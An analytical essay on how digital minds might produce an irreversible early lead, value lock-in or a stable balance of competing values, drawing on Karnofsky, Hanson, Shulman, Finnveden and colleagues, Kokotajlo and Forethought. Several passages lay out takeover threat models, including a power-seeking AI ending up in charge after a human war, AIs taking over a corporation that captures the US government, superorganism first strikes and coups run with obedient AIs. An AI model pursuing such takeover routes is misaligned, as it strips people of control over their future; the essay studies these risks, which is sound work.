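# Digital minds and the long-term future: early decisive advantage, value lock-in, or a lasting equilibrium of competing values

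## What would digital minds change, and which three futures are in dispute?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Engineers might make one by copying the working structure of a human brain or by designing one from scratch. Either way, it would be software, so a computer could copy it exactly, run it faster, save it and restart it from the saved point. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers who write about the long-term future think these properties could change who holds power and for how long, and perhaps whether a society ever has to change again.

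People disagree about where digital minds would lead. Some think whoever first has them in large numbers will gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Others fear that one set of values will become fixed for millions of years. A third possibility is that many groups with different values will hold power and compete in a lasting order that none of them understands or controls. Nobody can test any of this yet, so the evidence consists of economic reasoning, history and facts about computers.

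### What changes when a mind is software

The easiest digital mind to picture is a computer simulation of a particular person, living in a virtual environment and reacting to every virtual event as that person would. Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described this case in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021).

Much of what digital minds would change depends on the ability to copy them. A digital worker facing a hard problem could make several hundred copies of herself, have each try a different approach, keep the one that did best and copy it many times. Karnofsky had argued earlier that a machine for duplicating people could cut the economy's doubling time from a few decades to a year or even a month, and he expects digital people to have an even larger effect. Copying also has political uses. In the essay *Persistent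 Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of a Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would diverge as they had different experiences, but they would start out more like him than any human deputy was.

Karnofsky suggests that digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. At a thousand times the speed, a mind would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that if wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion, people with biological brains would see a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Those who just wanted to live out their natural lives in safety might then have reason to make society far more stable than it has ever been. Operators could also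 slow minds down to save money, so that a copy made for one task could finish it and retire to a slower life that costs less to run.

Digital minds need not age, but it is less clear how much this matters. Human rulers die, and their successors have other ideas. Finnveden and colleagues report that the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also report an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons before they die of old age. Robin Hanson, an economist and the author of *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of brain emulations ("ems"), is sceptical for a different reason. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that firms,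 cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He also expects younger, more flexible workers to replace each em after a career of limited length.

Whoever can save a mind can also restore it. The restored mind would have no memory of anything since the save, and no chance of having changed its opinions in the meantime. Karnofsky extends this to whole communities: software running a virtual society could watch for some forbidden change, such as a new ruler or a new dominant religion, and return the society and everyone in it to an earlier state. Finnveden and colleagues have a less drastic use in mind. An institution facing an unfamiliar question could start up a fresh copy of a mind that holds the institution's original values, brief it and ask it to decide. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American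 constitution. (Error correction, a standard technique for repairing damaged data, would keep the saved copy intact.)

All of this gives power to whoever runs the hardware. A digital mind exists only while somebody keeps a computer running, and whoever controls a virtual environment controls everything its inhabitants see and feel. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* describes a fairly benign version of such a world, in which the law treats digital people as persons and requires each to start with a prepaid server contract lasting until at least a hundred years after the birth of the biological original. Even there, the server's owner may switch them off when the contract ends. In the harsh version, anyone with a server may run copies of anyone, for experiments or forced labour.

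In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson accepts part of this. He expects that people with direct access to the computers could read the surface of an em's thoughts and end the local copies. But he doubts this would add much to what a police state already gets from listening to everything people say and controlling their news, because rebels can talk indirectly and enforcers can be lazy, corrupt or rebellious themselves. The point about enforcers is strongest when they are a varied group with human failings, and weaker if the powerful use copies of themselves as monitors, as Karnofsky suggests.

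Whether digital minds would be conscious hardly affects which future arrives, though it heavily affects how good that future would be. Karnofsky believes that sufficiently accurate simulations of humans would be conscious. But he adds that unconscious duplicates would still do the work, believe they were conscious, and try to expand through space and preserve what they cared about.

### Copied brains and designed minds

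The main authors differ in the kind of mind they mean. Hanson means brain emulations, which are digital minds made by copying particular human brains. They have human motives and social habits, and they need to earn a living. Karnofsky's central case is digital people "just like us", perhaps made by uploading, but he uses the term for any digital being with moral standing and at least human ability. He thinks it reasonably likely that digital people would be quite different from present-day humans by the time anyone could make them, or soon after.

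Finnveden and colleagues write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They mention emulations as a convenient way to record what somebody valued, since one could ask the emulation, but their argument doesn't depend on them. MacAskill expects the vast majority of future beings to be AIs with preferences chosen by their makers.

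The difference affects the argument in two places, the first of which is timing. Karnofsky concedes that neuroscience is nowhere near the understanding that uploading would need. He guesses computing power is the easier part. In 2021, a computer costing about $10,000 came within a factor of ten of one best guess at what a brain requires, although a computer that met the high-end estimate would have cost around a trillion dollars. He expects digital people within decades only because he expects advanced AI to speed up research, in which case designed minds would come first.

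Designed minds also differ from emulations in loyalty. A ruler who governs emulations has to watch them, as rulers watch people now. MacAskill points out that a ruler whose subjects were designed to approve of the regime would need no surveillance. That would require engineers to give an AI a chosen goal and be sure that it has adopted it. This is the alignment problem, which Finnveden and colleagues say nobody has solved. Hanson's doubts about totalitarian control therefore apply most strongly to emulations, while the strongest claims about permanence concern designed minds.

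### Three pictures

If AI causes an explosion of research, Karnofsky suggests, being first by a few months could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. Someone with such an early decisive advantage could stop everyone else from catching up. The result would be a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to effectively control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise kept out of sight. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

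The worry about value lock-in is that the range of values powerful actors might ever hold will shrink sharply at some point and never widen again. This could happen through conquest, a treaty, or a generation designing its successors to agree with it. The people who made the choice might have deliberated for centuries or decided in a few hours. Afterward, nobody with power would be likely to want anything else.

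In a many-valued equilibrium, several value systems hold power and none displaces the rest. Each might expect to lose too much by attacking, or to gain more from trade than from war. The order would result from the balance among its members. Nobody would have designed it, and perhaps nobody could explain why it holds. Power would stay spread among different values, but other things could change. Hanson expects practices, organisations and relations to keep changing even after technology has nearly stopped.

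### How the dispute began

The dispute in its present form dates from July 2021. On July 13, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky (2021) argued that this century could determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years, because whoever ran the settlement of space might also decide which values the settlements would have. Two weeks later, in his post on digital people, he described the mechanism, virtual environments that reset themselves.

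Hanson replied that Karnofsky had left out cost. He argued that ems would have to work for a living, and that a society that paid for resets and spies would lose to societies that did not. He allowed exceptions for a world government with no outside rivals and for places much cheaper to defend than to attack, and said he worried about both.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a later post about his own series, Karnofsky called his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel supported it, with no in-depth technical report. He went through the reasons past rulers failed to keep things as they were, and judged that technology could remove most of them, including ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and the difficulty of watching everybody. The exception was competition between societies, which he saw no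 particular reason for technology to end. He did list ways it might end: one power pulls far ahead, the major powers divide the galaxy by agreement, or space settlements turn out to be easy to defend.

That is a real concession to Hanson, and it narrowed the disagreement to whether outside competition would persist. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, partly filled the technical gap. It mainly addresses what is feasible and only briefly discusses whether anyone would want lock-in.

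### Two earlier ways of dividing the future

Karnofsky ended his post with three categories of future. In full discretionary lock-in, a government, coalition or "negotiated setup" fixes any chosen features of its society indefinitely. In predictable competitive dynamics, military rivalry continues, and as a result the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings fill most of the galaxy. In true dynamism, the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because someone deliberately took steps to keep it that way.

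A 2022 forum post divided the possibilities differently, according to whether values would stay tied to competitive success. In its first scenario, a single AI system improves itself until it can shape everything, and keeps its goals fixed as it does so. In another, an economy of AI systems designs its own successors, and each system passes on its values perfectly, so the initial distribution of values becomes permanent. In the last, nobody can guarantee that their successors will share their values, and drift and competition keep changing the values that exist.

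| Picture | Karnofsky | Forum post of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Early decisive advantage | No category of its own; a large lead is one cause of full discretionary lock-in | One system takes off |
| Value lock-in | Full discretionary lock-in; arguably also the end point of predictable competitive dynamics | One system takes off; lock-in through perfect delegation |
| Many-valued equilibrium | Full discretionary lock-in, if several powers have divided up space | Lock-in through perfect delegation, if several value systems start with power |
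| Values never settle | True dynamism | Continuing competition |

The match is poor in the middle of the table. Both schemes put a world with one ruling value system in the same category as a world with fifty, if nothing changes afterwards. This grouping is reasonable for judging whether the future is predictable, but it hides most of what matters in judging whether the future is good.

The two also treat competition differently. Karnofsky thinks unrestrained competition would have a predictable result, because the same traits would keep winning. In the 2022 scheme, competition can continue for a very long time without making everyone converge, because what succeeds depends on the other competitors and on accidents of history. Hanson made a related complaint in his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), saying that MacAskill had confused two processes by calling both lock-in.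 In one, a single power takes over and imposes its values. In the other, decentralised competition selects the fittest values. Both can end in equally stable values, but only a takeover lets someone choose those values.

### What counts as lock-in

Karnofsky defines lock-in as a state in which key things about a society, such as who is in power or which ideology dominates, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Dynamism means that they change within decades, centuries or millennia.

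In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes fixed: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He considers a civilisation's future fixed when key aspects of it have become "almost impossible to change", as Finnveden and colleagues quote him.

The rulers of a regime might be able to rewrite its constitution tomorrow but never do so, because earlier rulers designed them to dislike the idea. It is then unclear whether change counts as impossible. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's test for this reason, since one would first have to specify which beings count and what options they have. MacAskill agrees, and thinks rulers who could change course but won't are one of the central cases that the term "lock-in" should cover.

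Another of MacAskill's cases is hard to fit into definitions based on fixed features, such as Karnofsky's. Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the sole dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. In either case, the country's system of government might change dramatically over the following ages, but the very long run might still depend on which country had won.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what an extremely well-informed observer could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer possibilities have any real chance afterwards. The observer knows as much as if he had watched millions of similar civilisations, but still treats things like the weather as random.

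Let V be the set of values that powerful actors might end up adopting. Global value lock-in happens when every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller subset V′, and it has become very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside V′. Lock-in need not last forever; millions of years are enough if the effect on how good the future is would be substantial.

This definition handles both hard cases because it depends on what will probably happen, not on what somebody could do. It also implies that if careful reflection would eventually lead every civilisation to the same values, reaching them locks nothing in, because V was small from the start. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, calls it the best definition he knows of, and this report uses "value lock-in" in this sense from here on.

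The definition is imprecise. Words like "notable" and "much smaller" set no threshold, and MacAskill concedes that no clear boundary separates lock-in from other lasting effects of early events. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a worse problem, which is that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled outlook of a society that has reflected at length and remains open to argument. Calling something locked in therefore does not settle whether it is bad.

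### How the pictures combine

The definition allows V′ to have more than one member. If three powers with different values divide the galaxy and none will ever change its values or lose its share, the result is both a many-valued equilibrium and a value lock-in. MacAskill describes how two countries might reach such an outcome by building their military and police AI to obey a treaty and each verifying that the other has done the same. Finnveden and colleagues mention a route that needs neither an agreement nor a singleton. If many independent groups send out waves of colonisation in different directions, global coordination may become permanently infeasible, which they also count as lock-in.

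An early decisive advantage is a way to gain power, and it doesn't determine how the winner uses that power. A singleton run by an elected world government could keep changing its values as long as its voters changed theirs. Bostrom also says a singleton might contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, or might arise without any winner if all advanced cultures accepted fundamentally the same values.

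One of these futures can also turn into another, and change toward lock-in is probably more likely than change away from it. Karnofsky notes that a society opposed to lock-in has to keep refusing it, while a society in favour may need only a few years in power. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point about any stable state. If a civilisation has a fixed chance of entering one each year and lasts long enough, it should be expected to end up there. An open society could try to push that chance close to zero, but by their reasoning, a society that kept it there forever would already have made at least one of its features permanent.

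## Could the first group to have digital minds gain a lead that nobody could reverse?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Because this definition concerns what the actor could do, a government might have such an advantage and never use it, or try to use it and fail.

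It is hard to say in advance how large a lead would be enough. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, in which participants applied his definition to historical cases, including the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred soldiers. Others objected that European diseases contributed heavily to the Spanish victories and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI seeking power would have allies too, and that it might advise one side in a human war and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

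The other case was the United States when it alone had atomic bombs, which may not have given it a decisive advantage. One participant thought it could have used them to dominate the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. A third added that American leaders would probably have refused to gamble their country's survival on even odds, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might accept.

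### How months could become centuries

Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but a group with one good digital researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. It can set them to work on better software and chips. The same budget then pays for more researchers, or smarter ones, who start on the next round of improvements.

A whole economy could go through a similar loop. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the starting point is that once machines can do all mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, who then produce more output. Growth would keep getting faster. (Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.)

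Karnofsky claims that a few months' lead could be worth several centuries. For three months to be worth three hundred years, research would have to go 1,200 times faster than it does now. Minds running at a thousand times human speed would do 250 years of thinking in three months, but they would still have to wait for cells to grow and for builders to finish factories. The claim is therefore easier to believe about mathematics and software than about manufactured goods.

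How much a lead is worth depends on how fast everyone is growing. Suppose two groups follow exactly the same path, with the second a time L behind the first. If capability doubles at regular intervals of length d, the leader has 2^(L/d) times as much as the follower. With a lead of six months, this gives:

| Doubling time | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 |
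| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |
| 2 weeks | about 8,000 |

The top row roughly matches how fast countries' output has doubled in recent history, which is why few people worry about a six-month lead in economic growth today. But in every row, the ratio between the leader's strength and a follower's stays the same as long as the doubling time does. A leader four times as strong as each of its followers will still be four times as strong a century later, and four followers acting together could match it.

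The ratio rises only if growth itself keeps speeding up. The simplest example is hyperbolic growth, where capability at time t is x = C/(T − t). Here C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. Capability doubles every time the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The follower's formula goes to infinity later, at T + L, and the ratio between the two groups is

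(T + L − t)/(T − t) = 1 + L/(T − t).

If the leader stays six months ahead throughout, it is only 10% stronger than the follower five years before T. It is twice as strong six months before T, seven times as strong one month before, and more than 180 times as strong one day before.

Forethought applies the same curve to national economies, with each country's growth rate proportional to its size. In this model, a country that starts out larger reaches infinite output sooner. If it starts twice as large as another, the smaller country will only have doubled in size by then.

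This result needs two assumptions. One is about how strongly existing research capability speeds up further progress. The exponent p measures this in the equation dx/dt = a·x^p, where x is capability and a is a constant. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays fixed. If p is even slightly above 1, the ratio grows without limit. If p is below 1, perhaps because each discovery is harder than the last, the ratio falls towards 1 and the lead gradually stops mattering. Nobody knows what p would be for research by digital minds, and it could change over time.

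The other assumption is that each group learns only from its own work. If the follower can copy the leader, L shrinks. If L shrinks in proportion to the time remaining before T, the ratio never rises, however fast the groups grow.

Real growth can't go to infinity. At some point the leader has roughly the best technology that physics allows, and its growth slows. The follower reaches the same point a time L later. A six-month lead could therefore make the leader overwhelmingly strong, but only for about six months.

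To make the advantage irreversible, the leader would have to use that time, perhaps to disarm its rivals or shut down their research. Forethought describes a quieter option, claiming resources in space. Far more energy is available there than on the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country that produced 90% of the world's output when space opened up, and claimed 90% of the solar system, would keep that share even after everyone else had caught up technologically. Its rivals would have good reason to object, and Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space. Hanson doubts that even a power that dominated the Earth's civilisation could do so forever, because he expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

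### Would loyal copies widen the gap?

The arithmetic treats each group as a single agent. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that a group of brain emulations might actually behave like one. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. An emulation might be willing because it regards a copy saved last night as itself, and so sees deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other emulations might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country.

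Such a group could use working methods that self-interested workers would resist. Tiredness and boredom make people much less productive, so the group could save a digital worker's state when she is at her best, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task and delete each copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. He expects larger gains from testing methods of education on thousands or millions of copies and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. The group could also pay for these experiments without relying on patents, because copies who shared its aims would limit their numbers to keep their wages from collapsing.

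In an unregulated market, Shulman argues, owners would keep copying emulations until wages fell to the cost of renting hardware. Even a modest advantage would then let one lineage outbid the others for computers, and self-interested emulations who lived on their wages could no longer afford to exist. A country could ban these practices, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would have to drop their bans or fall further behind, and with a large enough lead, the leading country could disarm them.

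A superorganism might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely, but with retaliation that would kill 90% of the attackers. Self-interested people would each face a 90% chance of death, which is a good reason not to attack. A superorganism already deletes members every day, and it could replace those it lost once it had used the spoils to build new hardware.

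Shulman also saw a peaceful route to a singleton. Two governments that distrusted each other could send inspection teams, made up of copies from both sides, into each other's territory. If the inspectors were regularly reset to a saved state, they could not bring home military secrets, so each side could admit them at less risk. Many superorganisms might merge into a single world order in this way without any of them defeating the others.

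In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson replied that both evolution and human organisations achieve a lot of value sharing on small scales, such as within a brain or a team, but much less on larger ones. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values drift apart, and finding and removing the differences may take a lot of work. Constantly restarting everyone from one central copy would avoid this but throw away what each copy had learned, and the best all-rounder may be much worse at any given job than the best specialist.

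Hanson also thought that emulations ("ems") could get most of the gains through ordinary property, contracts and trade. An em could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay to stay alive. This would select somewhat for ems who accept such deals, but they would not need to be devoted to anything. Hanson allowed that copies of one intensively trained worker would coordinate a bit better than strangers do, but he saw no reason for this to produce much more coordination at the scale of a civilisation.

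I think Hanson's argument about contracts is convincing for productivity but leaves Shulman's point about countries mostly intact.

A country that let firms copy workers under contract would still outgrow one that banned copying, but it would be less united. Its competing firms would want to sell their technology abroad, which would help other countries keep up. The argument about war is also weaker without general loyalty, because the people who decide to attack would need everyone who expected to die to consent, or at least obey.

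### Can one project outrun everybody else?

Hanson thinks a takeover would need something much more sudden than a productivity edge. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says the only scenario that seems remotely capable of producing one is the one people associate with Bostrom's book, in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Hanson has debated this scenario, nicknamed "foom", at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that someone could find a design that lets a machine improve very quickly from stupid to superhuman. Hanson has long replied that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements, which different people make in different places and then trade. To take over, one project would have to improve faster than everyone else combined.

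That would be hard for a small team. The 2014 discussion started from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant suggested that the team could steal what it needed, but Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob everyone else.

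He took a different possibility more seriously. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% once people revalued those resources. This would have to happen quickly and surprise most people, because otherwise investors and governments would buy in early.

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. For much of history, a thirty-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer the world, but since industrialisation it probably has been. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, it would be between about four months and three years during an AI takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. Nobody kept a thirty-year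 lead during the Industrial Revolution, when spies had decades to steal from whole economies, but a single company would only have to keep its secrets for a few years.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If 90% of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that blows equally on both cars, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

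Public research helps every project advance, including those that are behind. If a project's secret ideas put it three years ahead, and everyone then starts to innovate ten times faster, the same secrets put it less than four months ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that if a project produced only a small part of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

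In the hyperbolic formula, the cars without wind correspond to a fixed L, and public research shrinks L. One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, which would make the correction matter less. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said his model was a bit janky.

He still thinks that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He pictures it taking over the US government from within, through lobbying and activism aided by advanced technology, rather than fighting a war against the United States. By then, he thinks, AIs would probably have taken over the corporation itself. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. They still disagree mostly about whether anything smaller could do it.

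### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. Forethought examines this possibility but sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

Trade makes such a lead harder to gain. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If growth started speeding up everywhere at once, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States, because the larger bloc would grow faster. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

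Forethought thinks the leader in AI might gain a lead that nobody could reverse. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar increase would bring the United States' share to about 70%, if the eightfold rise is applied to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

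No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips depends on firms in several countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, knows. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But because every country would shrink by the same proportion, one that had produced more than half of world output would still do so. If its economy were doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon make up the loss.

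Copying is a more serious obstacle to an irreversible lead. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Foreign buyers could take robots apart to see how they work.

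Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn a lot by telling workers in, say, Germany how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid very profitable sales, and Chinese companies might take the business.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects copying to become much harder once AIs do the research, because no human would know the important secrets and a human spy could not join a virtual company of AIs. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument is good for research secrets but weaker for robots and other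 products, which a rival can still buy and dismantle.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks an alliance would be the most likely way to do this, with the United States and its allies extending their current controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group might also seize power in a coup and use obedient AIs to automate the government and much of the economy. It could then block technology sales that businesses and voters would otherwise have insisted on. If someone had learned how to make AIs reliably obedient, those AIs would give the group the unity that Hanson doubted emulations would have.

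Potential members also have a reason to stay out of a dominant bloc. If 51 of 100 equals can combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together anyway, and that a single country would face less risk of a split because its government could stop a faction from breaking away.

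A company could keep its secrets more easily than a country could, but it would start much smaller. Suppose a company controlled all the best AI and owned $1 trillion worth of machines, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion of physical capital. If rivals would catch up in nine months, the company would have to double its stock of machines about every month to overtake the rest of the world first, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after the arrival of human-level AI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. According to a later note to the essay, faster doubling is more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first. Either way, the government would have strong reasons to step in before the company became a military threat.

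### How long do leads last today?

Leads in AI are currently short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. Since February 2024, the leader has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

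Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. The gap was slightly wider than in October 2025.

Four months may be an underestimate. The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, although the companies that host open models may worsen their results on private tests.

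The pattern since GPT-4 fits Kokotajlo's correction reasonably well. Progress on the index has sped up, from 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning to 14 for those with it, and leads have shortened. But this is weak evidence, because more companies competing at the frontier would also shorten leads.

The index shows little sign of research continuously speeding itself up. Since September 2024 the top score has followed a straight line, whereas a strong feedback loop might be expected to bend it upwards. However, a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of research, so the straight line cannot show whether p is above or below 1. Humans also still directed the research during this period.

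Today's short leads would matter much more if growth were faster. A seven-week lead makes almost no difference in an economy that doubles every thirty years. It would put the leader ahead by a factor of three if capability doubled every month, and by a factor of 128 if it doubled every week. Leads are short partly because companies sell access to their best models and announce what they have achieved. A government or company that cared more about dominance than revenue could keep its models and results secret, but it would lose money and trading partners that it might need to stay ahead.

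The index could also miss a decisive lead while it was forming. It would not register a model that its makers kept secret. And because it ranks individual models, it could show a new company in first place every few weeks even if those companies were all in one country that was pulling away from the others. A lasting gap between countries that widened as progress sped up would be much stronger evidence that someone was gaining an irreversible lead.

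## Could digital minds and their institutions keep the same values for millions of years?

A lead over everyone else gives the winner power for the moment, but it determines the long-run future only if the winner's aims stay the same. Rulers have never been able to ensure that, because their heirs and deputies wanted other things or foreign armies conquered them.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, first posted in October 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let an institution keep the same values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The institution would store an exact record of its goals and staff itself with digital minds that pursued them faithfully. These minds would need only roughly human ability. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could survive nearly any threat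 to its existence.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible. They don't claim that anyone will build one, and they allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goal they could never change. They also think stability might take much less effort than they describe. The world's values might settle without anyone planning it if people no longer aged, all major technologies already existed, engineers could easily give an AI any goal, and no goal made its holders more competitive than any other.

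### Keeping a perfect record

Writing lets people influence the distant future, but only roughly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think of a technology invented last year. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a founder, or a designed mind that had discussed at length with the founders exactly what they meant. An institution could therefore preserve complicated goals, such as making all major decisions democratically or always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

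The record also has to survive damage. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a file, and each has a 1% chance of going wrong in any given year, regardless of what happens to the others. Every year the institution compares the copies, accepts the majority version and rewrites any copy that differs. With three copies, this fails only if at least two go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is

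3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to go wrong, and the chance drops to about 0.001%. Further copies help about as much each time:

| Copies | Average time between failures | Chance of failure within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | practically certain |
| 3 | 3,400 years | practically certain |
| 5 | 100,000 years | practically certain |
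| 7 | 3 million years | 29% |
| 9 | 82 million years | 1.2% |
| 11 | 2.3 billion years | 0.04% |

Fifteen copies would do nearly as well over a billion years as eleven do over a million.

Real hardware is far more reliable than this. Finnveden and colleagues link to a calculation for a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) in ordinary computer memory, where a given bit flips about once in 67 billion days. If the operators stored every bit five times and corrected errors daily, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years intact. Keeping all five copies at each of five sites, in case of fires or earthquakes, would take 25 times the original storage. That would be expensive for everything a civilisation ever recorded, but cheap for the minds of a few decision-makers. More efficient codes than plain repetition would reduce the storage needed.

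Errors can also build up while a mind is running, from one operation to the next. The simplest remedy is to do each part of a computation several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. As in the table, each extra pair of copies cuts the failure rate by a factor of roughly 30. If a computation has w operations, the error rate per operation must shrink in proportion to 1/w to keep the overall risk constant. This takes a number of copies proportional to log w, so the total work grows in proportion to w log w. The logarithm grows so slowly that this is practical even for enormous computations. Finnveden and colleagues take the result from a line of work that the mathematician John von Neumann began in the 1950s.

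All of this assumes that the computer stores discrete numbers, as practically all AI systems do, and that errors are independent. The second assumption is much easier to break. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the copies need to be far apart. But distance doesn't help if every site installs the same faulty update or runs software with the same security hole.

Shared failures also limit what copying can achieve. If something has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the institution will probably lose its record within a million years, however many copies it keeps.

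### Why a perfect copy can still change its values

Error correction makes sure that a computer runs a mind's program correctly, but it can't prevent changes that the program itself produces, and a mind that learns is supposed to change. An institution's staff would have to learn about new situations and adjust their habits to deal with them.

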